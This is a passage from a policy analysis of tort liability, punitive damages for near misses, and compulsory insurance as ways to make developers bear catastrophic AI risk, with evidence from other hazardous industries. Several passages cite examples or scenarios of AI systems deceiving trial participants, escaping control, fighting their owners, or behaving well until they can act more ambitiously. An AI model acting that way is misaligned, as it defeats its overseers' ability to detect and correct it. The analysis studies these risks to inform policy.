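(The saving of $530 million is slightly more than the benefit to society because the award counts the whole $1 trillion, including the $60 billion that the developer would pay anyway.)

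The developer can pay the full award only if the chance of a near-miss lawsuit is at least 1.7 per cent, about 17 times the chance of the catastrophe. Weil expresses the same rule in terms of the number of warning shots per catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. He doubts that they would do much about the most extreme risks if there were only ten.

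Extinction is much harder to cover. A one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the award is that cost divided by the chance of a near-miss lawsuit, even a developer with $200 billion could pay it only if the chance of a lawsuit was at least 40 per cent.

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) also raises some doubt about the multiplier itself. It shows that under some ways of setting penalties, dividing the harm by the chance of punishment doesn't produce the best deterrence, and the right penalty may be lower or higher. The chance of a lawsuit also depends on things that have little to do with safety. Hugging Face hasn't sued OpenAI, so even if the break-in was a near miss, Weil's remedy would so far have cost OpenAI nothing.

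### Two hundred to one

In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits this ratio. In 1996 it struck down an award with a ratio of 500 to 1. In 2003 it rejected one of 145 to 1 and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

A 9-to-1 limit would cap the punitive award in the clinical trial at $90 million, or 4.5 per cent of the $2 billion that Weil's method requires. The company would still want to avoid near misses, but it would gain nothing from reducing the risk of catastrophe. If it had halved that risk, the uncapped award would have fallen from $2 billion to $1 billion, but the capped award would have stayed at $90 million. The limit would allow the full $2 billion only if the near miss itself did about $222 million of harm.

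Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. The most helpful is probably a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. A near miss involves the same kind of potential harm. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't parties to the lawsuit, which would include nearly everyone at risk from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Courts also compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make $2 billion look excessive.

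A statute might help. Weil told AXRP that if a legislature announced the rule in advance, companies would have the fair warning that due process requires. That reasonably answers complaints about surprise, but it doesn't clearly solve the problem of punishing a company for risks to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature could instead let the state collect the money as a civil penalty. The state could claim to represent everyone the developer had put at risk, though the argument over proportion would continue because the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

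### Punishing a company that meant no harm

The ordinary rules for punitive damages are a separate obstacle because they require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs to have great difficulty proving in most AI cases. The clinical-trial company, for example, never wanted its system to deceive anybody. Under his proposal, it would owe punitive damages if it had been merely negligent or, under strict liability, even if it had taken reasonable care.

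Weil argues that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence. Compensatory damages can be too low to deter a well-meaning company, and its lack of malice doesn't reduce the harm a catastrophe would do. But many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and to them a $2 billion punishment for a company that did its best looks unjust. Polinsky and Shavell add that punishing a corporation often hurts its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible.

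State courts could drop the requirement, but Weil doesn't expect them to. He told AXRP that courts had not followed the advice of Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious people than I am". He has more hope for legislation. State legislatures can change their tort law for AI alone. Judges would find that limit harder to justify, and Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the required change in doctrine would affect all of tort law. Legislation can also take effect before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

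The statute should also specify who gets the money. A participant who suffered $100,000 of harm would receive $20.1 million, which might tempt some people to join a dangerous trial. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The developer would still pay the same amount, so this wouldn't weaken the deterrent as long as victims kept enough to make suing worthwhile.

### What the jury would have to estimate

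A jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was, say, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Weil replies that each side would bring experts, as in other technical cases. He thinks random errors matter little as long as juries don't consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect.

Errors in estimating very small probabilities may not cancel out. The correct probability in the clinical trial is 0.2 per cent. If half of all juries chose a figure ten times too low, 0.02 per cent, and half chose one ten times too high, 2 per cent, their awards would be $200 million and $20 billion. The average would be $10.1 billion, about five times the correct amount. A developer expecting awards that high on average might cancel a release that would do more good than harm.

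Juries also have to award less against a developer that has made its system safer. If they would award $1 billion against the developer in the running example with or without the $300 million precaution, it would have no reason to buy the precaution. Trout expects courts' risk estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, so developers would learn little about which risks to reduce and might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He would rather have the government charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk.

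This objection is strongest when nobody measured the risk before release. A developer that had tested its model before and after adding the precaution could show the jury the difference, and the chance of a smaller award would give it a reason to run those tests. But a developer that expected bad results might avoid testing. A legislature could reduce that temptation by telling juries to assume a high risk when the developer has no test results.

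Weil points out that almost no state allows damages for what a dead person's life was worth to that person. The estate can claim medical bills and suffering before death, and relatives can claim for their own losses. Under those rules, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because there would be no bills, no suffering and no surviving relatives. Weil doubts that any court would apply them so literally. Still, a statute should set a value for each life lost, such as the $10 million that federal agencies use, so that the parties don't have to argue about it.

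### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to give juries less to estimate. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, deals with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He is less worried about this than some people, but wants a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. His rule combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and this formula for damages:

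D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators choose M, a sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. N is not an amount of money here but the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
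- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

The clinical-trial system acted as an agent and deceived people, and its owners may have monitored it negligently, so N could be 3. With M at $10 million and F at 2, the total damages would be $160 million. With F at 5, they would be $2.5 billion, close to Weil's total. If the jury then found no negligent monitoring, N would be 2 and the damages would fall to $500 million. The total therefore depends heavily on the legislature's choice of F, and when F is 5, one disputed finding changes it by $2 billion.

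Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil sees the value of that but finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every warning sign the same weight, and some of the signs are matters of degree. It also gives developers no credit for a precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe without removing any of the eight signs. But developers would know exactly what to avoid, which is an advantage over asking a jury to estimate a 0.2 per cent chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said that if governments enforced this rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

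Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year simplifying Weil's formula so that juries could apply it almost mechanically. Weil liked the idea but didn't think the technical work was ready. A legislature could write such a formula into law and revise it later.

### Hiding the small accidents

Near-miss damages give developers a reason to prevent near misses, which is not quite the same as preventing catastrophes. Suppose the earlier developer with $60 billion could spend $20 million to prevent nine out of ten near misses without reducing the chance of the $1 trillion disaster, perhaps by training its model not to cheat in the situations where people usually catch cheating.

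If courts don't divide the award, this lowers the developer's expected punitive damages from $100 million to $10 million. The developer spends $20 million to save $90 million, while the world is no safer and loses most of its warnings. Dividing the award helps at first, because rarer near misses then lead to larger awards. But when the chance of a near miss falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the developer can pay only $60 billion of it. Its expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $600 million, so suppressing the small accidents still saves it money.

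Weil acknowledges this danger. The terms EP and EA in his formula are meant to reduce it by concentrating punitive damages on injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer would then gain little from eliminating only the harmless kinds of accident. This is sensible, but it requires a jury to know which fixes make a system safer and which merely make it look safer, and even AI researchers often find that hard to tell.

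A developer might also conceal accidents that it failed to prevent. Mandatory incident reports would make this harder, especially if they covered incidents with few or no victims. The reports would also help courts estimate the chance of a near miss, which they need in order to divide the award by it.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Hanson expects near misses to be common because the foom scenario requires so many things to go wrong together. For each complete disaster, he thinks there should be many cases in which the system tries to hide its plans and fails, or escapes but can't do much damage. Weil adds that the remedy can work even if few near misses happen, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system will probably have one before it causes a catastrophe. If the threat of punitive damages made developers careful enough, they might never have to pay any.

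But the most dangerous system may be the least likely to give a warning. The clinical-trial system revealed itself because it risked getting caught for the sake of one study. Weil himself says that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious. Its developer would then pay nothing before the catastrophe and could pay very little afterwards.

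When Filan pressed him on this point, Weil answered that even a capable system might act too early, because waiting would give its developers time to retrain it and change its goals. The attempt might then fail, and the people it harmed could sue. Developers also can't know in advance that a system will be patient enough to wait. This is plausible for some systems, but Weil conceded that he doesn't know how often catastrophic failures would have smaller versions, and that some might have none.

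Biological weapons are a more familiar example. The only warning may be a failed plot, and if it injured nobody, there would be no compensatory damages to add punitive damages to. If warnings turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the US government does for new drugs. He also wants compulsory insurance, which would make a developer pay for the risk as soon as it released a model.

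## Requiring insurance, and deciding on caps and public backstops

In the running example, 999 releases out of 1,000 cause no disaster, and their developers never pay for the risk they took. Compulsory insurance would charge all 1,000 of them. Suppose the developer makes one such release a year and an insurer covers the full $1 trillion of harm. The accurate premium is $1 billion a year, before the insurer's costs and profit. The $300 million precaution cuts the premium to $500 million, so it pays for itself within the year.

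An insurer can charge a developer for the risk of a disaster that comes without warning, whereas courts can award near-miss damages only after a near miss. The insurer also bases the premium on its own estimate of that risk, so a developer that underestimates the danger doesn't pay less.

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy could release its model only if its investors put up enough capital to insure it themselves. He admits that this is partly regulation.

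### How an insurer can reduce risk

Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the tools insurers use against it, and most would apply to the developer whose model helped wreck the water company's pumps.

The insurer can charge a premium that reflects the risk. If the developer has a 10 per cent chance of facing the $40 million claim, an accurate premium is $4 million, and adopting the $2 million safeguard removes nearly all of it. The insurer can also leave the developer to pay the first part of any claim. If it can't measure how much the safeguard helps, it can make the safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). It can then inspect the developer, much as American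 Nuclear Insurers, which covers American power stations, sends its nuclear engineers to the plants and adjusts each plant's premium for what they find. Finally, the insurer can refuse to sell a policy, which has the same effect as an official denying a licence if the law requires insurance.

Insurers do this out of self-interest. Once an insurer has sold a policy, any fall in risk saves it money, and LawAI adds that safer customers let insurers cut premiums and win more business. But a liability insurer loses money only when a policyholder has to pay, so it can also profit by making accidents harder to prove. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about policyholders.

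### When insurance works as regulation

Trout argues that insurance prevents more harm than moral hazard adds only if companies are taking too little care for reasons an insurer can correct, and the insurer has both the means and the motive to correct them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

He expected the main reason in frontier AI to be that developers are judgment-proof, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. Insurers could probably cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have hundreds of billions in assets, so they could pay that much anyway, though many start-ups couldn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks three other problems matter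 more: companies are racing for market share, founders are overconfident, and safety research benefits rivals as much as the company that pays for it. Large developers might still be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but insurers couldn't add much to what they have.

Several conditions affect whether an insurer makes a serious effort. Trout's industry contacts told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Clear, strict liability also helps, because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Under negligence, an insurer that covered every developer might prefer the industry's standards to stay low, since courts compare a defendant with its peers.

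Insurers find deliberate crimes harder to deal with than accidents. Kidnap insurance, for example, can make a person more attractive to kidnappers. This suggests that compulsory cover would do more to prevent loss of control over an AI system than to stop a criminal from using one to create a computer worm. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they didn't foresee, such as the September 11 attacks, although governments and markets didn't foresee those either.

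Trout compares two ways of writing a mandate.

| | The mandate he expects to achieve little | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover? | Many developers and businesses that deploy models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms? | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| May the insurer exclude weapons or failures of critical infrastructure? | Yes | No |
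| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it? | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own |

A company that buys cover from a captive, an insurer it owns, is insuring itself. Trout would ban this because a captive does what its parent wants. Weil's exception for self-insurance makes sense if the problem is that developers can't pay for the harm they cause, but he also wanted someone more cautious than the developer to judge the risk, and self-insurance removes that check. An overconfident developer with equally overconfident investors could insure itself and continue its work.

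No insurer is likely to sell the policy that Trout recommends. He expects a few specialists to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, and he expects supply to run out well below $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they couldn't agree on one, it would force insurers to offer cover jointly, which would probably cost more than a mutual.

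The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price one developer's risk accurately, given the trouble insurers have had with cyberattacks. Trout concedes much of this but replies that an insurer can at least charge more to a company that operates on a larger scale. Such a premium might discourage some releases, but, like a tax on model size, it wouldn't reward a developer for buying the $300 million precaution.

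### What insurers would sell in 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 groups of insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude them. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a mention of AI in a complaint could cancel the cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

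AIG has permission to exclude AI claims from its policies but has said it has no current plans to do so. Older policies often don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC study summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in such policies. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks.

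Some specialists offer cover. Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million for customers that pass its safety certification, which includes outside tests every quarter. Either policy would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Ordinary policies almost certainly excluded the worst cases even before AI became a concern, because they don't cover warlike acts, radiological harm or failures of critical infrastructure.

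Frontier developers can buy somewhat more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure. That would pay for the ruined pumps seven times over, but it is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company warns in its share filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover.

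### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. An accident could have bankrupted any company that built a reactor, and insurers had no claims history. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers pooled $60 million of cover, the federal government promised another $500 million, and the act capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, and Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modeled on the nuclear scheme.

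Congress has changed the arrangement since then and extended it to 2065. It now works in layers:

- The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute, wherever the accident happened. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, which comes to about $15 billion for some 95 reactors. Nobody pays more than about $25 million per reactor in a single year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive.
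- Liability stops there. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't set any money aside for it.

The industry's layer dates from 1975 and gradually replaced the government's $500 million. For large commercial reactors, the public backstop is now a promise that Congress will consider the matter.

After a serious release of radiation, an operator has to give up most of its defences, including the defence that it took reasonable care, which makes its liability strict in practice. Its liability is also close to exclusive, because its cover pays for anyone who is legally responsible, such as the supplier of a faulty valve. This spares victims from having to sue many companies and insurers from having to cover the same accident many times.

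The bargain created an insurer with a strong interest in safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American Nuclear Insurers shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants. The utilities also formed a mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

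European countries have a similar scheme with smaller sums. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, the operator provides at least €700 million, its government another €500 million, and the member states together a final €300 million. Tran questions whether public money should support AI companies this way, because their products are less clearly a public good than vaccines or clean energy.

CSIS points out that nuclear reactors are few, stay in one place and have a single regulator, whereas a fault in one AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. This is a serious problem for insurers of the businesses that use AI. It matters less for insurers of frontier developers, who are even fewer than nuclear operators, but one fault could still lead to an enormous number of claims against the same policy.

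### Should liability have a limit?

Trout (2024) proposes a similar bargain for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute could define them by the amount of damage, the type of weapon, the technical failure or the infrastructure affected. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance for that amount. It could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

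He gives several reasons for the cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap set well above its assets and backed by insurance would make more money available for compensation. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive, and society would lose benefits that the developer doesn't capture. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would release less instead.

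Weil rejects the nuclear model, in which the public bears any harm above the liability cap. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but not for AI. He adds that safety regulations have almost entirely stifled nuclear power. He wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In his view, a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

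The running example supports Weil on the incentive. With a $200 billion cap, the $300 million precaution saves the developer only $100 million on average, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. The cap weakens incentives most for the richest companies. A developer worth $2 trillion could pay for the whole disaster, so without a cap the precaution would be worth $500 million to it. A cap well above that developer's assets would have to exceed $2 trillion, but American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all their business. Trout's argument works much better for a start-up worth $10 billion.

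But he has a point about cheaper precautions. Once the developer has taken the expensive precaution, the $40 million safeguard would still reduce its expected liability by $50 million under a $200 billion cap, but by only $5 million under a $20 billion cap.

The cap also affects whether the developer releases the model. The table compares the original release, which earns the developer $600 million, with one that earns it $1 billion. Either would bring everyone else $1.4 billion in benefits. In both cases, liability is strict and premiums are accurate.

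| Rule | Release earning $600 million | Release earning $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Cancelled; society gains nothing | Goes ahead with the precaution; society gains $1.6 billion |
| $200 billion cap | Goes ahead without the precaution; society gains $1 billion | Goes ahead without the precaution; society gains $1.4 billion |
| $200 billion cap, and a rule requiring the precaution | Goes ahead with the precaution; society gains $1.2 billion | Goes ahead with the precaution; society gains $1.6 billion |

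Weil is right about the more profitable release, because the cap's only effect there is to remove a good precaution. Full liability would stop the other release, so Trout is right about that one, although Weil would rescue it with a subsidy. A cap combined with a safety rule does at least as well as unlimited liability in both cases, provided that officials know which precaution to require. Nuclear power has always had both a cap and a safety regulator. A legislature that copied only the cap would be making a mistake, because it would weaken developers' incentive to take precautions without requiring them to take any.

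### How much cover would be enough?

In the running example, an accurate premium is a thousandth of the sum insured, and taking the precaution halves that premium. The precaution therefore breaks even at $600 billion of cover, the same figure as for liability.

| Cover for the disaster | Accurate premium without the precaution | What the precaution saves |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (AIUC's largest policy) | $50,000 | $25,000 |
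| $300 million (OpenAI's reported cover) | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $2 billion (Trout's suggested minimum) | $2 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion (his estimate of the most one company could buy) | $20 million | $10 million |
| $600 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

The largest policy Trout thinks possible would provide a thirtieth of the coverage the developer would need. A $600 billion policy would put more than half of American insurers' surplus at risk on a single company.

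The gap is smaller if the insurance pays only after the developer has spent its own assets, as Weil would prefer. A developer with $200 billion in assets would then need $400 billion of cover, which is still 20 times what Trout thinks it could buy.

Counting ordinary accidents would make the precaution more valuable, because a $2 billion policy would also pay for harms far smaller and more likely than the $1 trillion disaster. But to save $300 million on that policy, the precaution would have to cut the chance of a full claim by 15 percentage points, and few developers would release a model with at least a 15% chance of causing such a claim.

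Real premiums would also be higher than those that accurately reflected the risk. Suppose an insurer charged 10 per cent, or $2 billion, for $20 billion of cover against a 1-in-1,000 risk. Halving the price for a developer with the precaution would save that developer $1 billion. But most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty about the risk, so the discount would probably be much smaller.

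The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover. But with $2 billion at stake, it gains only $1 million on average from the precaution, so it has little reason to impose a $300 million cost on its customer. It has much more reason to insist on cheap measures, such as keeping logs or investigating alerts before restarting a test. Insurance of the size now available could improve a developer's habits without persuading it to make its most expensive safety investments.

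### Bonds, pools and the state

A legislature could require the developer to deposit a *bond*, a sum that it loses if its model causes a disaster. A $600 billion bond would create the right incentive, but it is nearly three times what Anthropic would have even after its share offering. Tying up that much capital would also be wasteful. If the capital cost the developer 3 per cent a year, the bond would cost $18 billion a year, or 18 times the expected harm from the release. A bond of a few billion dollars makes more sense, to ensure that a small developer can pay for a moderate accident.

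An industry pool like the nuclear one could be much larger, because members pay only after an accident. Five developers that each promised $120 billion would reach $600 billion without depositing anything. The developer making the release would owe only a fifth of the bill, so the precaution would save it just $60 million on average. The other four would save $240 million between them, so they would have good reason to insist on the precaution if the pool's rules allowed it.

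However, the promises might be worth least when victims needed them, because an AI disaster could wreck the value of all five companies at once. The members would also need to inspect one another's models. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept inspectors from OpenAI, since it redacted METR's evidence to keep it from rivals. A mutual with its own staff and strict confidentiality would be more realistic.

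*Catastrophe bonds* raise money from investors, who receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Google's parent company has used them for earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* mentions proposals to adapt such climate-risk products to AI. The whole catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars, so it couldn't supply $600 billion. A small issue could still be useful, because its price would give the public an estimate of the risk from investors who would lose money if they were wrong. The contract would have to define the disaster precisely to avoid disputes like the one between Merck, the drug company, and its insurers, who fought for years over whether a $1.4 billion cyberattack counted as an act of war before they settled.

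Only a government could supply most of the $600 billion. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop that would pay only after private insurance and an industry pool had run out. In a sketch that CSIS describes, AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, put private cover at about $500 million and the pool in the low tens of billions. They warn that the existing federal terrorism insurance scheme works in practice as a subsidy.

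The effect on developers would depend on what the government charged for its cover. Suppose private cover and the pool provided $20 billion and the government insured the other $980 billion. If the government charged an accurate premium, the $300 million precaution would save the developer $490 million on the public layer and $10 million on the rest. If it charged nothing, the precaution would save the developer only $10 million, and taxpayers would be insuring the disaster for free. Trout accepts that the fee he has proposed is really a tax, and officials setting it would have the usual difficulty of estimating the risk from each release.

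## Checking the theory against other hazardous industries

Economists have tested whether charging companies for risk makes them more careful. They were able to do this with gas stations when one US state abolished public insurance that had cost the stations almost nothing. They have run similar tests on oil drillers, chemical companies and doctors. The results mostly support liability and insurance when accidents are small and common, though malpractice is an exception.

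### A flat fee or a price for risk

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that charged every owner the same fee per tank, typically about $100 a year, and raised most of their money from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

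Private insurers charged more to insure tanks that were likely to leak. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A corrosion-proof double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, allowing for interest. Owners in Illinois had no such reason to buy the better tank.

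Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61 per cent |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46 per cent |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49 per cent |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities. That comes to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which saved about $400 million at an average clean-up cost of $125,000. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures alone don't explain the difference.

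The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. Michigan also started with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve. Owners with private insurance might have had more reason to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised their premiums, but Yin and colleagues think inspections and fines of $11,000 a day made hiding them unlikely. Every owner had some kind of cover, so the study can't show the effect of liability alone.

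It is still a useful warning about public backstops. State officials were reluctant to withhold money from owners who had broken the technical rules, because the contaminated sites needed cleaning up whoever was at fault. A government that insured AI disasters would find it at least as hard to turn away the victims of a developer that had ignored the conditions of its coverage.

In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that small tank owners can escape fines by going bankrupt and may ignore safety rules. They find that insurance can work where fines and rules fail.

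### Texas drillers who could walk away

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. A small company can instead go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on oil and gas companies, most often because the company had closed and had no assets. These companies were judgment-proof in the same way that economists worry AI developers could be.

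Texas had tried to solve this in 1991 by requiring operators to post a bond, a guarantee that somebody would pay for the damage they left behind. But it let companies with clean records pay $100 a year instead, and operators chose that option in about three-quarters of licence renewals. In 2001 the legislature extended the bond requirement to all operators. A company with five wells could buy a $25,000 bond from an insurer. The premium was typically 2 per cent, or $500 a year, but a company that looked risky might pay 15 per cent, or $3,750.

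Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, relied on how Texas phased in the rule. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended on when it had first registered. For a year, bonded and unbonded companies therefore operated at the same time, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were.

About 6 per cent of producers left the industry because of the rule. Among the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7 per cent left in each year. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

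The environment seems to have benefited too. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, the number of orphan wells that departing companies left per lease fell by 65 per cent, violations of water protection and plugging rules by 25 per cent, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) by 69 per cent. *Risky business*, a summary from the American Economic Association (2019), reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones.

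The evidence on departures is stronger than the evidence on pollution. For pollution, Boomhower mostly compared Texas before and after the law, so something else might explain part of the improvement. He found no other change in Texas rules likely to have caused it, and a comparison with Louisiana gave a similar estimate for orphan wells. The blowout figure is the least certain, because he couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies.

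The bonds were also small. A company with 200 wells could cover them all with a $250,000 bond, or $1,250 a well, while plugging one well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. A small bond can keep out companies that no insurer trusts, but it doesn't pay for much of the damage.

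This is good evidence for requiring AI start-ups to carry insurance or post a bond, but much weaker evidence that the same requirement would change a company like Google. Large drillers barely reacted to the Texas rule, which fits Trout's doubt that $20 billion of compulsory cover would change how the richest developers behave.

### Moving the danger into another company

Liability can also lead companies to restructure instead of taking more care. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause disease many years later. They argued that a company could hand the dangerous work to a small firm, which might no longer exist when the victims sued. Using data on new small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability to more small corporations entering risky industries.

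Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, criticises this kind of study for comparing one industry with another. Hazardous industries might attract small firms for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports different results. It uses differences among state hazardous-waste laws to compare strict liability with negligence, making it one of the few direct tests of the choice that AI legislators face. Strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. The main weakness is that the reduction appeared only when the statistical model allowed for states adopting strict liability in response to pollution, although that is a reasonable assumption.

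The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provided a cleaner test. It made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some regional courts already protected parents this strongly, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that the extra protection raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. The companies did not produce more, but apparently spent less on pollution control. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition.

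That study covers continuing emissions, not sudden accidents, but it is the best evidence here that large corporate groups respond to liability. An article from the Strategic Management Society, *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, reports that an extra layer of companies was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions, a much larger figure. This correlation doesn't show that extra layers cause more emissions, since groups with many layers may differ from simpler ones in other ways.

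Companies can also sell their hazardous assets. In *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. They found that large companies often sold old wells to smaller ones. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that had never changed hands. Some of these sales make sense, because a small company with lower costs can keep an old well running profitably. Companies also choose which wells to sell, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sales caused the difference in plugging.

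In *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026), Hausman says that policies must cover every owner so that "companies can't just walk away". An AI liability statute needs a similar rule. Making parent companies liable, as Shavell suggests, would deal with subsidiaries, but a developer might also sell an old model, or the team that runs it, to a company with no money. The statute should specify who pays if the model later causes harm.

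### Doctors and pilots

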